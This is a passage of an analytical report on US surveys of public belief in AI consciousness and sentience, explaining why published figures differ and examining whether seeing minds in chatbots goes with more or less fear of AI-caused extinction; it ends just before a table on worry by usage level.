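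In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola, one of the team, and the philosopher Brad Saad, 67 experts on subjects such as digital minds, AI and forecasting gave a median probability of 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. Those who chose to work on digital minds may well have already believed they were possible. Yet Caviola says in PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. Asking whether something is possible in principle is different from asking for a forecast, but the 23% figure hardly suggests that the public is more credulous than the specialists.

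The public was more likely than the AI researchers to think that an AI would need subjective experience for certain tasks. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need it to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, compared with 43% of the researchers. The figures were 61% and 33% for being a fair judge, and 31% and 21% for chatting online without the other person realising that they are talking to an AI.

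Someone who thinks good therapy requires feeling, and then gets good advice from a chatbot, has a reason to conclude that the chatbot feels. Most AI researchers would reject that inference in at least some of these cases, because they think a system can perform well without experience. The inference could be wrong even if chatbots turned out to be conscious. In May 2024 it did not lead the public to give much higher estimates for existing AI, perhaps because many people thought no AI could yet do jobs like therapy as well as a skilled human.

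## Why the surveys give such different figures

Surveys of US adults in 2023 and 2024 produced three figures that people quote for belief in machine minds: two thirds, one in five and 5%. These figures measure different things. Two thirds of respondents gave ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and about one in five said that some existing AI is sentient. The 5% is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that an AI with subjective experience exists, not the share of respondents who believe one does. In the same survey, 18% thought that one probably existed already.

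The surveys differ in the answer format, the mental capacity in question, the machine that people had in mind and the sample. A few pairs of results differ mainly in one of these respects, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

### The answer format

Suppose 100 people rate ChatGPT on the scale that Colombatto and colleagues used, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). In this hypothetical sample, 40 people choose 1, 35 choose 2 to 20, 15 choose 21 to 50, and 10 choose a number above 50.

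| Way of reporting the invented answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Share who see some possibility (above 1) | 60% |
| Share who think it more likely than not (above 50) | 10% |
| Median | Between 2 and 20 |
| Mean, if each group averages the middle of its range | About 17 |

The median falls between 2 and 20 because, when the answers are ranked, the 50th and 51st both fall in that range. All four results are correct, yet one journalist could write that most people think ChatGPT may be conscious and another that hardly anyone thinks it is.

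The 10% figure also depends on people reading the scale as a measure of confidence. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT has a little consciousness might read it as a measure of degree and choose 30, and so would not be counted in the 10%.

If the same 100 people had to choose between yes, no and not sure, the 40 at the bottom would presumably say no and the 10 at the top would say yes. The other 50 have no obvious answer, though a person at 5 would probably say no and a person at 45 might say "not sure". The share saying yes could therefore be close to 10% even though nobody had changed their mind.

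The real answers from 2023 were less lopsided than these. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) gives their median as 16. A third of respondents chose 1, so the lower half can have added at most about 3 points to the overall average of 25.56, and the upper half must have averaged at least 45. A fair number of people evidently saw more than a faint possibility.

The labels at the ends of a scale also affect the figures. In an experiment by Carter Allen and Caviola, participants rated an AI's capacity to suffer from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to humans), and the average was 9.5 before they interacted with it. A person who is sure that the AI suffers slightly should choose a low number on that scale but a high number on a scale of confidence that it suffers.

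Even forecasts of the same event can depend on how the question is asked. Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist in a given year, and asked the other half when the chance would reach a given level. Among the public, the first group's median probability for 2100 was 60%, while the second group's median year for reaching 90% was 2075.

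These answers are hard to reconcile, probably because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". The median member of the public separately put the chance of "never" at 25%, which leaves at most 75% for AI ever having experience. Roughly half of those asked for a year must therefore have named one for a probability higher than their own estimates allowed. The two formats produced much closer answers about when the chance would reach 50%.

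### Consciousness, sentience and subjective experience

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers use "consciousness" and "sentience" inconsistently and that some treat them as interchangeable. Survey respondents are unlikely to use the terms more consistently unless they read a definition first.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows most clearly how the figure depends on the mental capacity in question, because it asked the same people, in the same format, whether any AI already had each of several capacities. While 18% of the public thought that some AI already had subjective experience, only 6% thought that some already had positive and negative experiences. Changing the capacity alone therefore cut the figure by two thirds.

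This helps to explain a large gap between two surveys that asked Americans about ChatGPT in the summer of 2023. In one, 67% rated its consciousness above the lowest point on the scale, while in the other only 10% called it sentient. The difference in format probably accounts for most of the gap. But someone who thought ChatGPT had bare awareness, without pleasure or pain, could also have rated its consciousness at 20 and truthfully denied that it was sentient.

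### Whether the public shares the philosophers' concept

Philosophers count both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenal consciousness, since there is something it is like to do either. *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, a 2010 paper by the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, tested whether other people also group them together. It described a simple robot that picked out a red box in one story and received an electric shock in another. Philosophers tended to say that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain. Most other people said that it saw red but did not feel pain.

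Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. They suggested that people instead divide mental states by whether they feel good or bad. If Sytsma and Machery are right, people who are surveyed about phenomenal consciousness will substitute something more familiar, such as emotion or perception.

One reply is that "see" can be used without implying experience. People might say that an automatic door "sees" a customer coming, and those who say that a robot sees red may likewise mean only that it detects the colour. If so, they could have the philosophers' concept but not have been using it. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found in 2008 that people readily say that a corporation intends or decides something, but not that it feels joy or depression. This suggests that people treat feeling as a special kind of mental state, although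 it doesn't show that they would count neutral experiences, such as seeing a colour, as the same kind.

*Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* reports an experiment in which participants read about a humanoid that either had or lacked consciousness. Of the 94 who read about the one without consciousness, 68 found such a being conceivable. They also tended to deny it free will, while those who read about the conscious humanoid tended to grant it. So most people can separate how a being behaves from whether it has any experience, a distinction central to the philosophers' concept. But the story drew this distinction for the participants, and a person rating ChatGPT may not think of it unprompted.

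The American surveys of chatbots can't settle the matter. Dreksler and colleagues list a possible difference between lay and expert concepts as a limitation of their survey. They found that 25% of the public thought some AI already perceived and was aware of the world, about four times the share who thought some AI had good or bad experiences. Sytsma and Machery's account predicts such a gap, but so does the reply that people use words like "perceive" for mere detection.

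In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, consciousness ratings for ChatGPT rose mainly with ratings of experience. But the ten states in the experience score were all emotional, including fear, guilt, pleasure and resentment, and none was a neutral experience such as seeing a colour or hearing a tone. The result shows that people connect consciousness with feeling, which both sides of the dispute would expect.

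### The machine that people have in mind

A question about whether any existing AI is sentient should get at least as many yes answers as a question about ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is an existing AI. In AIMS, about 19% of respondents said that some existing AI is sentient, and 10% said that ChatGPT is.

Ladak and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of how people rate different entities. Each of their 975 US participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency (making plans and working towards goals, and exercising self-control) and two about experience (pain and pleasure).

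| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated AI | 21.85 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 4.86 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) |
| Highest-rated AI | 39.42 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 16.87 (Jennie) |
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 |

The robot puppy ranked last among the AI systems for agency and first for experience. ChatGPT was in the middle for agency, and its experience rating was statistically indistinguishable from those of a rock and a hard drive. The companion chatbot Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience. A respondent who pictures a lifelike robot when asked about "AI" will therefore give higher ratings for experience and lower ratings for agency than one who pictures a program that negotiates and deceives.

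Whether a survey names a specific system may affect ratings more than which system it names. AIMS respondents in 2023 gave "robots/AIs" an average of 36.5 out of 100 for having feelings, more than twice the robot puppy's rating for pain and pleasure in Ladak and colleagues' study. The samples differed, but on AIMS's own questions, Prolific participants like those in Ladak and colleagues' study rated AI only about five points lower than a national sample did. A general category lets people imagine the most impressive machine they have heard of. Ladak and colleagues' participants also rated things like rocks, chimpanzees and humans, and a chatbot may seem to feel very little compared with a chimpanzee.

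People remain sceptical that an AI has feelings even when it is as humanlike as possible. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint by Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola, 3,455 participants across five experiments imagined advanced future AI systems. In the main scenario, as Caviola describes it, the participant has an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with a warm, friendly colleague named Emma, then learns that Emma is an AI and that experts unanimously agree that Emma has feelings. On average, participants rated Emma's feelings below an ant's, and 70% rated the ant higher.

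Ratings rose somewhat when the scenario made Emma an exact digital copy of a human brain or gave her a lifelike robotic body, but they stayed around the level of the ant. They rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. Many participants said they doubted Emma's feelings because Emma was not biological, so they may have been rejecting the premise that a machine could feel at all.

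These results seem to conflict with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which the public's median forecast was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. Caviola suggests that people are more open to the idea in the abstract than when they picture a particular case. That is plausible, but the questions also differed in other ways. The forecast was about any AI anywhere, so a person could expect some AI to have experience and still doubt that Emma has feelings. The forecast was also a probability, whereas participants rated the extent of Emma's feelings.

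Ladak and Caviola's averages also obscure a split over the more advanced systems, which many participants rated very low and others very high. Asked a general question about the future, 44% said AI could never have feelings, 25% said it might, and 31% were unsure. In AIMS, only about a quarter said AI could never be sentient. Question order may explain some of the difference, since AIMS respondents had already answered dozens of questions that treated sentient AI as a real prospect.

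### The sample

The sample seems to matter less than the other three causes, at least among US adults. Pauketat and colleagues' national and Prolific samples differed by only six points (17% and 11%) on whether sentient AI exists, far too little to explain the gap between two thirds and one in five. Six points does matter when comparing surveys that are only a few points apart, or when measuring how opinion changes from year to year.

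Careless and false answers distort low percentages the most. Suppose 5% of a sample say yes to everything. If 10% of the sample call ChatGPT sentient, only about 5% of the honest respondents do. If 67% rate ChatGPT above 1, about 65% of the honest respondents do.

### Belief or a way of speaking

All these percentages come from what people say, and people can say a chatbot is conscious for many reasons. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters distinguishes ten attitudes behind such statements, from pretence to delusion. Several could easily turn up in a survey. A respondent may give the answer that seems expected, because journalists and companies often describe chatbots as understanding and caring. Another may want to show support for AI or for an online community of Replika users. A third may think we should treat chatbots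 as conscious as a precaution, without judging that they are.

Peters also describes an in-between state, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A person may sincerely say that chatbots are conscious and yet, in a test of reaction times, link them more readily with words such as "unaware". Another may deny that a chatbot feels anything and yet be sorry for having insulted it. Surveys can't detect either case, because they record only what people are willing to report.

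Other research suggests that such mixed attitudes are common. A systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. They do so most when the system produces language and responds to what they say, as chatbots do. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), the same person may see a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. A single rating may therefore depend partly on what the person was last doing with a chatbot.

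Caviola proposes a stricter test of belief, which is whether people will give something up to spare an AI from suffering. But his experiment with Allen shows that this test can also mislead, because participants gave up money to spare a machine that most of them did not think could suffer much. They played a game in which they earned more if they harmed a version of GPT-4, which responded by describing its pain at length and begging them to stop. They declined to harm it in about two rounds out of five, although their average rating of its capacity to suffer was only 15.1 out of 100 even after the game. Many explained that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect badly on their character.

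This uncertainty also affects the claim about fear. A person who calls ChatGPT conscious out of politeness or playfulness has no new reason to fear it. If many yes answers are of this kind, a survey could find little connection between seeing minds in chatbots and fear, even if sincere belief does make people afraid.

### Which figure to use

No single number can stand for what the public thinks about minds in AI, but each of the published figures answers some question well.

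| Question | Suitable figure | US result |
|---|---|---|
| How many people rule out that ChatGPT is conscious? | Share choosing the lowest rating | 33% in 2023, 43% in 2024 |
| How many say that ChatGPT is sentient? | Share answering yes | 10% in 2023 |
| How many say that some existing AI is sentient? | Share answering yes, reported with "not sure" | 19% in 2023, with 39% not sure |
| How likely does a typical person think it is that some AI has subjective experience? | Median probability | 5% in 2024 |
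| How many think that some AI probably has subjective experience already? | Share choosing the current year | 18% in 2024 |

The full range of ratings is more useful than any of these percentages for assessing the claim about heavy users. Someone whose rating rises from 5 to 25 after a year of daily use has changed their view considerably, but would probably not say yes to a question about sentience either before or after.

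The headline "most people think AI is conscious" misreports the 2023 survey, which asked Americans about ChatGPT and didn't show that most of them thought it was conscious. The University of Waterloo came closer in the first line of its announcement, which said that two thirds of respondents think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness". But this still assumes that every rating above 1 expressed a degree of consciousness rather than uncertainty. The mistake also appears outside the press, as when Peters, who warns against treating survey answers as beliefs, writes that a majority of participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious.

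An accurate headline for that survey would be "Two in three Americans don't rule out that ChatGPT is conscious". A second line could add that half of all respondents, including those who ruled it out, gave a rating of 16 or less out of 100. For a story about how many people believe a chatbot has feelings, the better figure is the one in ten who said ChatGPT is sentient.

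## The 2023 survey that asked about chatbot minds and human extinction together

From May to July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 US adults how much of a mind large language models have and whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. No other survey is known to have asked the same people both questions. Those who saw more mind in language models tended to worry less about AI, contrary to the claim that people who see minds in chatbots fear AI catastrophe. But the researchers combined many answers into a few scores, and some answers within a score could be related to fear in opposite ways.

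### Sample and wording

The survey was a supplement to AIMS, separate from the main wave that spring. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They report that the sample came from Ipsos and other commercial panels. Its makeup was close to the census on age, education, income, race, gender and region, with most shares within two percentage points.

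The researchers used several names for the technology, including "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" and "chatbots". Bullock and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because the results don't depend on one term. But it also meant that the mind ratings were about current language models, while the extinction statement was about AI in general, including systems that don't exist yet. As with the AIMS question on existing AI, this mismatch would weaken any link between seeing minds in AI and fearing it.

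### Ratings of language models

Respondents rated current language models from 0 to 100 on 14 capacities. Five of the averages show that respondents rated the reassuring and the alarming capacities similarly.

| Capacity of current language models | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Friendliness | 51.4 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Having their own goals | 41.6 |
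| Self-awareness | 41.1 |

People rated language models only seven points higher for friendliness than for seeking power. They also rated the models slightly higher for seeking power than for having goals, although it is hard to see how a system could seek power without a goal. Many respondents were probably giving a general impression of the technology.

A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups: cognitive-relational (thinking and dealing with people), self-direction (having aims of one's own) and affective (feeling). The affective group corresponds to what Gray and colleagues called experience, and the other two roughly divide what they called agency. This division is useful for studying fear, because thinking well and getting on with people sound like the qualities of a good assistant, while a system that pursues its own aims might refuse to help. The four mind questions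 in the main AIMS waves covered thinking and feeling but not self-direction.

### How many people expected extinction

Among respondents with an opinion, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The share of all respondents was therefore lower. The statement gave no date, so those who agreed could have had either the next decade or the distant future in mind.

Bullock and colleagues report the average answers to this statement and to the three that AIMS uses to measure perceived threat, all on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

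| Statement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 | 2.03 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 | 1.93 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 | 1.80 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 | 1.75 |

The extinction statement had the lowest average and the widest spread. Its standard deviation was almost exactly 2.00, which is what it would have been if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. So many people held firm opinions on either side, even though the average was just below the midpoint.

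The extinction statement is also worded more strongly than the three threat statements. In it, AI is "likely" to end humanity, while in the threat statements AI "may be harmful", which is hard to deny of any powerful technology. Bullock and colleagues adapted the threat statements from a questionnaire about climate change and based the extinction statement on the public debate of 2023.

Only 10% of respondents said that ChatGPT is sentient. If about one in nine had no opinion on extinction, as with the threat questions in 2021, then at least three quarters of those who thought extinction likely did not say ChatGPT was sentient.

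### The negative correlation

The Sentience Institute's report on the supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, gives correlations between an index of mind in language models and several indices of attitudes to AI. In this sample, people who credited language models with more mental capacities tended to trust AI more and feel more positively towards it, and to score lower on the indices of risk, caution and perceived threat.

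The direction of a correlation doesn't show how strong it is. With 1,099 people, even a correlation of −.07 would be statistically significant by the usual test. At that strength, about 48% of the people who see more mind than average would be in the more worried half of the public, just below the 50% expected by chance. At −.40, the figure would be 37%. Either correlation would contradict the claim that seeing minds in AI goes with more fear, but only the stronger one would suggest that mind attribution has much to do with fear.

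The three negative correlations are also not separate pieces of evidence, because people who fear AI generally want to restrain it. Perceived risk, which Bullock and colleagues define as the average answer to the four statements in the table above, correlated at .60 with support for slowing AI development and at .64 with support for banning advanced AI. Any trait associated with less fear will therefore probably also be associated with less support for both policies.

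Survey respondents commonly give high answers to every question, which pushes the correlation between mind attribution and fear upwards. The 2023 survey still found a negative correlation, so the correlation among careful respondents was probably more strongly negative than the published figure.

### Fear of harm and fear of extinction

Only one of the four statements used to measure perceived risk is about extinction, so the combined score could correlate negatively with mind attribution even if the answers about extinction didn't.

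Answers to the extinction and threat statements are correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks people, is .88 for the four statements that Bullock and colleagues combined, which implies an average correlation of about .65 between pairs of statements. People who expect AI to harm them or their country are more likely to expect extinction too, so it would be a little surprising if mind attribution were linked to more of one fear and less of the other.

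If mind attribution correlates at −.20 with fear of harm, and fear of harm correlates at .65 with fear of extinction, the correlation between mind attribution and fear of extinction could still be anything from about −.87 to +.61. If mind attribution is related to fear of extinction only through fear of harm, the correlation will be −.20 × .65, or −.13. A positive correlation would require some people to see minds in AI and worry about extinction but worry little about everyday harm. Some AI enthusiasts may fit that description, because they expect AI to become extremely capable.

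### How an average can hide opposite relations

The mind index has a similar problem. Several of the capacities it covers are benign, such as friendliness and understanding or upholding human values. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity is unlikely to rate it highly on upholding human values. A negative correlation between such items and fear is therefore almost inevitable, and it shows little about whether people fear minds as such. Seeking power should correlate positively with fear, since people who believe that language models already seek power have an obvious reason to be afraid.

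An invented example shows how these relations could combine. Suppose that fear correlates at −.30 with ratings of cooperative capacities and at +.20 with ratings of self-direction, and that the two sets of ratings correlate at .30 with each other. A researcher merges them into one mind index that gives the cooperative set three times the weight, perhaps because it has three times as many items.

If both sets are on the same standardized scale, with weights a and b, the correlation between the index and fear is:

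r = (a × r₁ + b × r₂) ÷ √(a² + b² + 2ab × r₁₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two sets with fear, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The top of the fraction adds up the two relations according to their weights. The bottom is the standard deviation of the combined index, which puts the result back on the scale from −1 to 1. In the invented case:

r = (3 × −.30 + 1 × .20) ÷ √(9 + 1 + 6 × .30) = −.70 ÷ 3.44 ≈ −.20

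The index correlates negatively with fear, although one of its parts correlates positively. Weighting the parts differently would give a different result from the same answers.

| Weight of cooperative to self-direction ratings | Correlation of the index with fear |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | −.20 |
| 1 to 1 | −.06 |
| 1 to 3 | +.09 |

A researcher could report that people who see minds in AI fear it more, or that they fear it less, depending on whether the survey had more questions about goals and power or about helpfulness.

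The pattern is visible when the two sets are examined separately, and clearer in a regression that includes both. In the invented case, among people who see AI as equally cooperative, fear rises by .32 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in perceived self-direction. The plain correlation is only .20 because people who see more self-direction in AI also tend to see more cooperation, which is associated with less fear.

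Opposite relations of this kind occur in real data. In the population quiz that Colombatto and colleagues ran, people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while people who saw more feeling in it were more likely to ignore that advice.

The AIMS data are public, so anyone can check whether they resemble the invented case. The most useful analysis would correlate each of the 14 capacities with the extinction statement alone. With this many respondents, the margin of error for each correlation would be about .06, narrow enough to distinguish −.30 from +.20. If even higher ratings of power-seeking and independent goals were associated with less fear of extinction, that would be strong evidence against the second claim.

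### Experiments with an independent or feeling assistant

Experiments offer some evidence on whether self-direction frightens people. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, had US adults from Prolific read about Corion, a fictitious AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. They varied the description to make Corion autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. In one example, a cool breeze led it to abandon its calculations and read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

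Participants then responded to the three AIMS threat statements, which are about robots and AIs in general. The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived threat | Effect of sentience on perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
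| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | +0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No clear effect |

Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect was small. It was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was barely significant (p = .043). Sentience raised perceived threat in one of three experiments.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience frightens people when they take it to imply autonomy. In the second experiment, participants read only about Corion's feelings, or lack of them. Those who read about the sentient version rated its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100, although they hadn't been told it was autonomous. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers told everyone whether Corion was autonomous, so participants had less reason to infer it from sentience. Sentience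 then no longer made a clear difference to perceived threat.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers also mention that they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI, and a single result from 256 people could be partly due to chance. If their explanation is right, it is another reason to analyse self-direction separately, because in a survey that asks only about feelings, a link with fear could come from what respondents assume about the AI's aims.

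The experiments also suggest that the invented correlation of +.20 may be too high. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 63 points, from 12 to 75 out of 100. Survey respondents' ratings usually differ by much less. If their ratings of self-direction had a standard deviation of 30 points, and the effect on perceived threat were proportional to the difference in ratings, the experiments would imply a correlation of roughly .05 to .13 between self-direction and perceived threat. With +.10 in place of +.20, the combined correlation in the invented case would be −.23, so the cooperative items would dominate even more.

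But an assistant that prefers reading about wind to doing sums does not seem very threatening, and describing an AI that seeks power might have a much larger effect. The experiments also asked about general harm rather than extinction, and the same description can affect answers to related questions differently. In all four experiments, people who saw more threat also tended to support bans on advanced AI (r = .45 to .58), yet describing Corion as autonomous never raised support for bans.

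Neither description lowered perceived threat in any experiment, so the negative correlation in the 2023 supplement probably didn't arise because self-direction or feeling reassures people. More likely sources are the benign capacities, which the experiments didn't vary, and people's existing attitudes to AI. A direct test would describe Corion to some participants as upholding human values and to others as indifferent to them, while keeping its autonomy and feelings the same.

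### Exposure to AI, trust and perceived risk

Bullock and colleagues studied how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulation. Their published correlations omit the mind ratings but include exposure to AI and trust in it, which can help examine why people who view AI favourably might fear it less.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Exposure to AI and perceived risk | −.11 |
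| Exposure to AI and trust in AI | .49 |
| Exposure to AI and trust in AI companies | .41 |
| Exposure to AI and support for slowing AI development | −.21 |
| Trust in AI and perceived risk | −.43 |

Trust in AI is the average of how far people trust chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. It has a large positive correlation with exposure. If both followed a bell curve, 66% of the more exposed half of the public would be in the more trusting half. Perceived risk has a small negative correlation with exposure. On the same assumption, about 46% of the more exposed half would be in the more worried half.

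The exposure score gives reading and watching things about AI as much weight as interacting with it, so it doesn't measure use alone. The two answers correlate at .57, so many people follow AI in the news but rarely use it, or the reverse. News about AI could make people more worried, while using it could make them less worried.

The formula for the invented mind index also applies here. With equal weights, an overall correlation of −.11 means that the two answers' correlations with perceived risk must add up to about −.19. If reading and watching had no relation to perceived risk, interacting with AI would correlate with it at −.19. If reading and watching went with slightly more worry, say +.10, the correlation for interaction would be −.29. If most of the relation came from reading and watching, the correlation for interaction could be close to zero. The published average doesn't show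 which is true, so the link between use and fear could be much stronger or weaker than −.11.

Trust accounts for the negative relation between exposure and perceived risk. If exposure were related to perceived risk only through trust, the correlation between them would be .49 × −.43, or −.21. The actual figure, −.11, is only half as strong, so some other influence must work in the opposite direction. A partial correlation, which estimates how two measures are related among people with the same score on a third, shows how much:

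(−.11 − .49 × −.43) ÷ √((1 − .49²) × (1 − .43²)) ≈ +.13

Among people who trusted AI equally, those with more exposure saw slightly more risk in it, perhaps because they had read more about its dangers. Some of the difference may also come from people who choose high answers throughout the survey and so report both high exposure and high risk.

The regressions on policy show a similar change. With only demographic traits in the model, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with .16 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development. When Bullock and colleagues added trust in government, companies and AI, the coefficient was .04, indistinguishable from zero. The same additions changed the coefficient for support for bans from −.06 to +.09. More exposed people were therefore less supportive of slowing AI mainly because they were more trusting, or because of whatever made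 them more trusting.

The final model, which also includes perceived risk, lists a coefficient of +.16 for exposure and slowing AI development. That figure and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government, so they are probably a copying error. A nearly identical model with a simpler measure of trust in government gives −.03.

### Trust as a common cause

Trust could explain the central result in the same way. People who like and trust AI may rate language models generously on everything from friendliness to self-awareness and also expect little harm from them, while people who dislike AI may call it both stupid and dangerous. The mind ratings and the fear would then be negatively related even if neither influenced the other.

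Trust in AI could by itself explain a moderate negative correlation between the mind index and perceived risk. Trust correlates at −.43 with perceived risk. If it also correlated at .30 with the mind index, trust alone would produce a correlation of −.13 between the index and perceived risk. If it correlated at .50 with the index, it would produce a correlation of −.22. Correlations of .30 and .50 are ordinary for survey answers about the same technology.

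Mind attribution and perceived risk can correlate negatively overall but positively among people with the same level of trust in AI. If mind attribution correlated at .50 with trust but at only −.10 with perceived risk, the negative correlation would be weaker than trust alone predicts. Among people who trusted AI equally, those who saw more mind in it would then be slightly more worried, as happened with exposure.

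Bullock and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variance in their key measures, which covered trust, perceived risk and support for regulation. They ran this test to check whether collecting all the answers in one questionnaire had distorted the correlations, and they took a figure below 50% as mildly reassuring. But a factor of that size could well reflect how favourable people are to AI in general.

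Trust might instead be a step between seeing a mind and feeling safe. A person who comes to believe that a chatbot understands human values may trust it more and so worry less. Mind attribution would then reduce fear, but only when the traits attributed are reassuring. The order could also be reversed, if people who become frightened of AI stop trusting it and then refuse to credit it with friendliness or good values.

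Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by adjusting for trust. The correlation between high mind ratings and low fear disappears after the adjustment whether trust causes both or seeing a friendly mind creates trust, which then reduces fear. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change what people believe about an AI's capacities, as in the experiments with Corion, and then measure both trust and fear of extinction.

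Part of the overlap may also come from the questions. Saying that language models uphold human values is close to saying that they can be trusted, so an index with many such items will correlate with trust almost by definition, and with less fear because people who trust AI tend to fear it less. A fairer test of the second claim would compare people who trust AI equally, using ratings that don't imply the AI is good or bad, such as whether it has its own goals.

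## Whether frequent users, or people who see minds in AI, fear it more

The negative relation in the AIMS supplement comes from one sample in the summer of 2023, and pollsters have surveyed Americans about AI many times since. Pollsters often ask how much people use AI, and occasionally whether it could end humanity, but no known poll reports how catastrophic concern differs between frequent users and everyone else. Several polls show that frequent users are more positive about AI in general, but it is unknown whether they are also less worried about extinction.

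### Polls about extinction

The most relevant data come from YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. It asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very and 16% not at all, while 18% were not sure. Both this question and the AIMS statement that AI is likely to cause extinction measure catastrophic concern, but they differ because a person can be very concerned about something unlikely.

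YouGov also asked the same people how often they use AI tools and how likely AI systems are to develop consciousness. About 18% used AI at least daily. Some 7% said that some AI systems were already conscious, another 33% expected AI to become conscious, 33% thought it wouldn't, and 27% were not sure. Like the AIMS supplement, the YouGov survey therefore asked the same people about both AI minds and extinction, although it asked about AI systems in general and not about chatbots.

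YouGov's published tables break the answers down by gender, age, race, education, politics, income and region, but not by how often people use AI or whether they believe in conscious AI. Anyone with the individual answers could quickly produce both breakdowns.

The 7% are fewer than 80 people, so the margin of error on their answers would be about 14 points. Even if all of them feared extinction, they would make up less than a sixth of those who do. It would be better to compare the 40% who think AI is or will be conscious with the 33% who think it won't be, because these groups are large enough to detect a difference of about nine points. This also suits the subject, since extinction is a worry about future AI.

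In YouGov's surveys, the share of people concerned about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June and 45% in spring 2026. Between the last two surveys, the share using AI at least weekly rose from 32% to 37%. As with the AIMS trends, this doesn't show that the new users and the newly worried are the same people.

MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, describes a YouGov survey of 1,110 US adults from late 2024 that comes close to addressing this question. In the survey, 36% of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. If people who claim to know a lot about AI are mostly heavy users, then heavy users may fear extinction more than other people do, even if they like AI better.

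Frequent users tend to say they understand AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users judged 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, about the same as the overall average of 48%. A group of people who say they know a lot about AI may therefore include many confident users and few experts. It may also include people who read a lot about AI but seldom use it, and people who pick the top answer to every question.

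A further problem is that people who claim to know a lot about AI are less likely to answer "not sure". In the spring 2026 poll, 45% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 55% of those who gave an opinion. A group in which everyone gave an opinion would therefore look ten points more worried than the public, even if its opinions were divided in the same way as the public's.

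Leaving out people with no opinion can reverse a comparison. In another survey, YouGov asked, without naming AI, whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Of all respondents, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. The technology workers look slightly more worried, but among people with an opinion, 46% of them were concerned, compared with 48% of the public. The gap between 36% and 49% in the late 2024 survey is probably too large to disappear this way, but it could well shrink.

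*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* provides one other hint that enthusiasm and catastrophic concern can go together. It examined what predicts several attitudes to ChatGPT, including the view that it is a danger to humanity. People with negative attitudes to AI were more likely to hold that view, but among women in the Serbian sample, so were those with positive attitudes. The researchers suggest that enthusiasts may know more about ChatGPT, including its risks. Because this result appeared in only one subgroup, it may easily be due to chance.

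### General worry about AI

There is much more evidence on general worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed figures by how often people use AI, from a probability-based panel of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it up to "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day. The table gives the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

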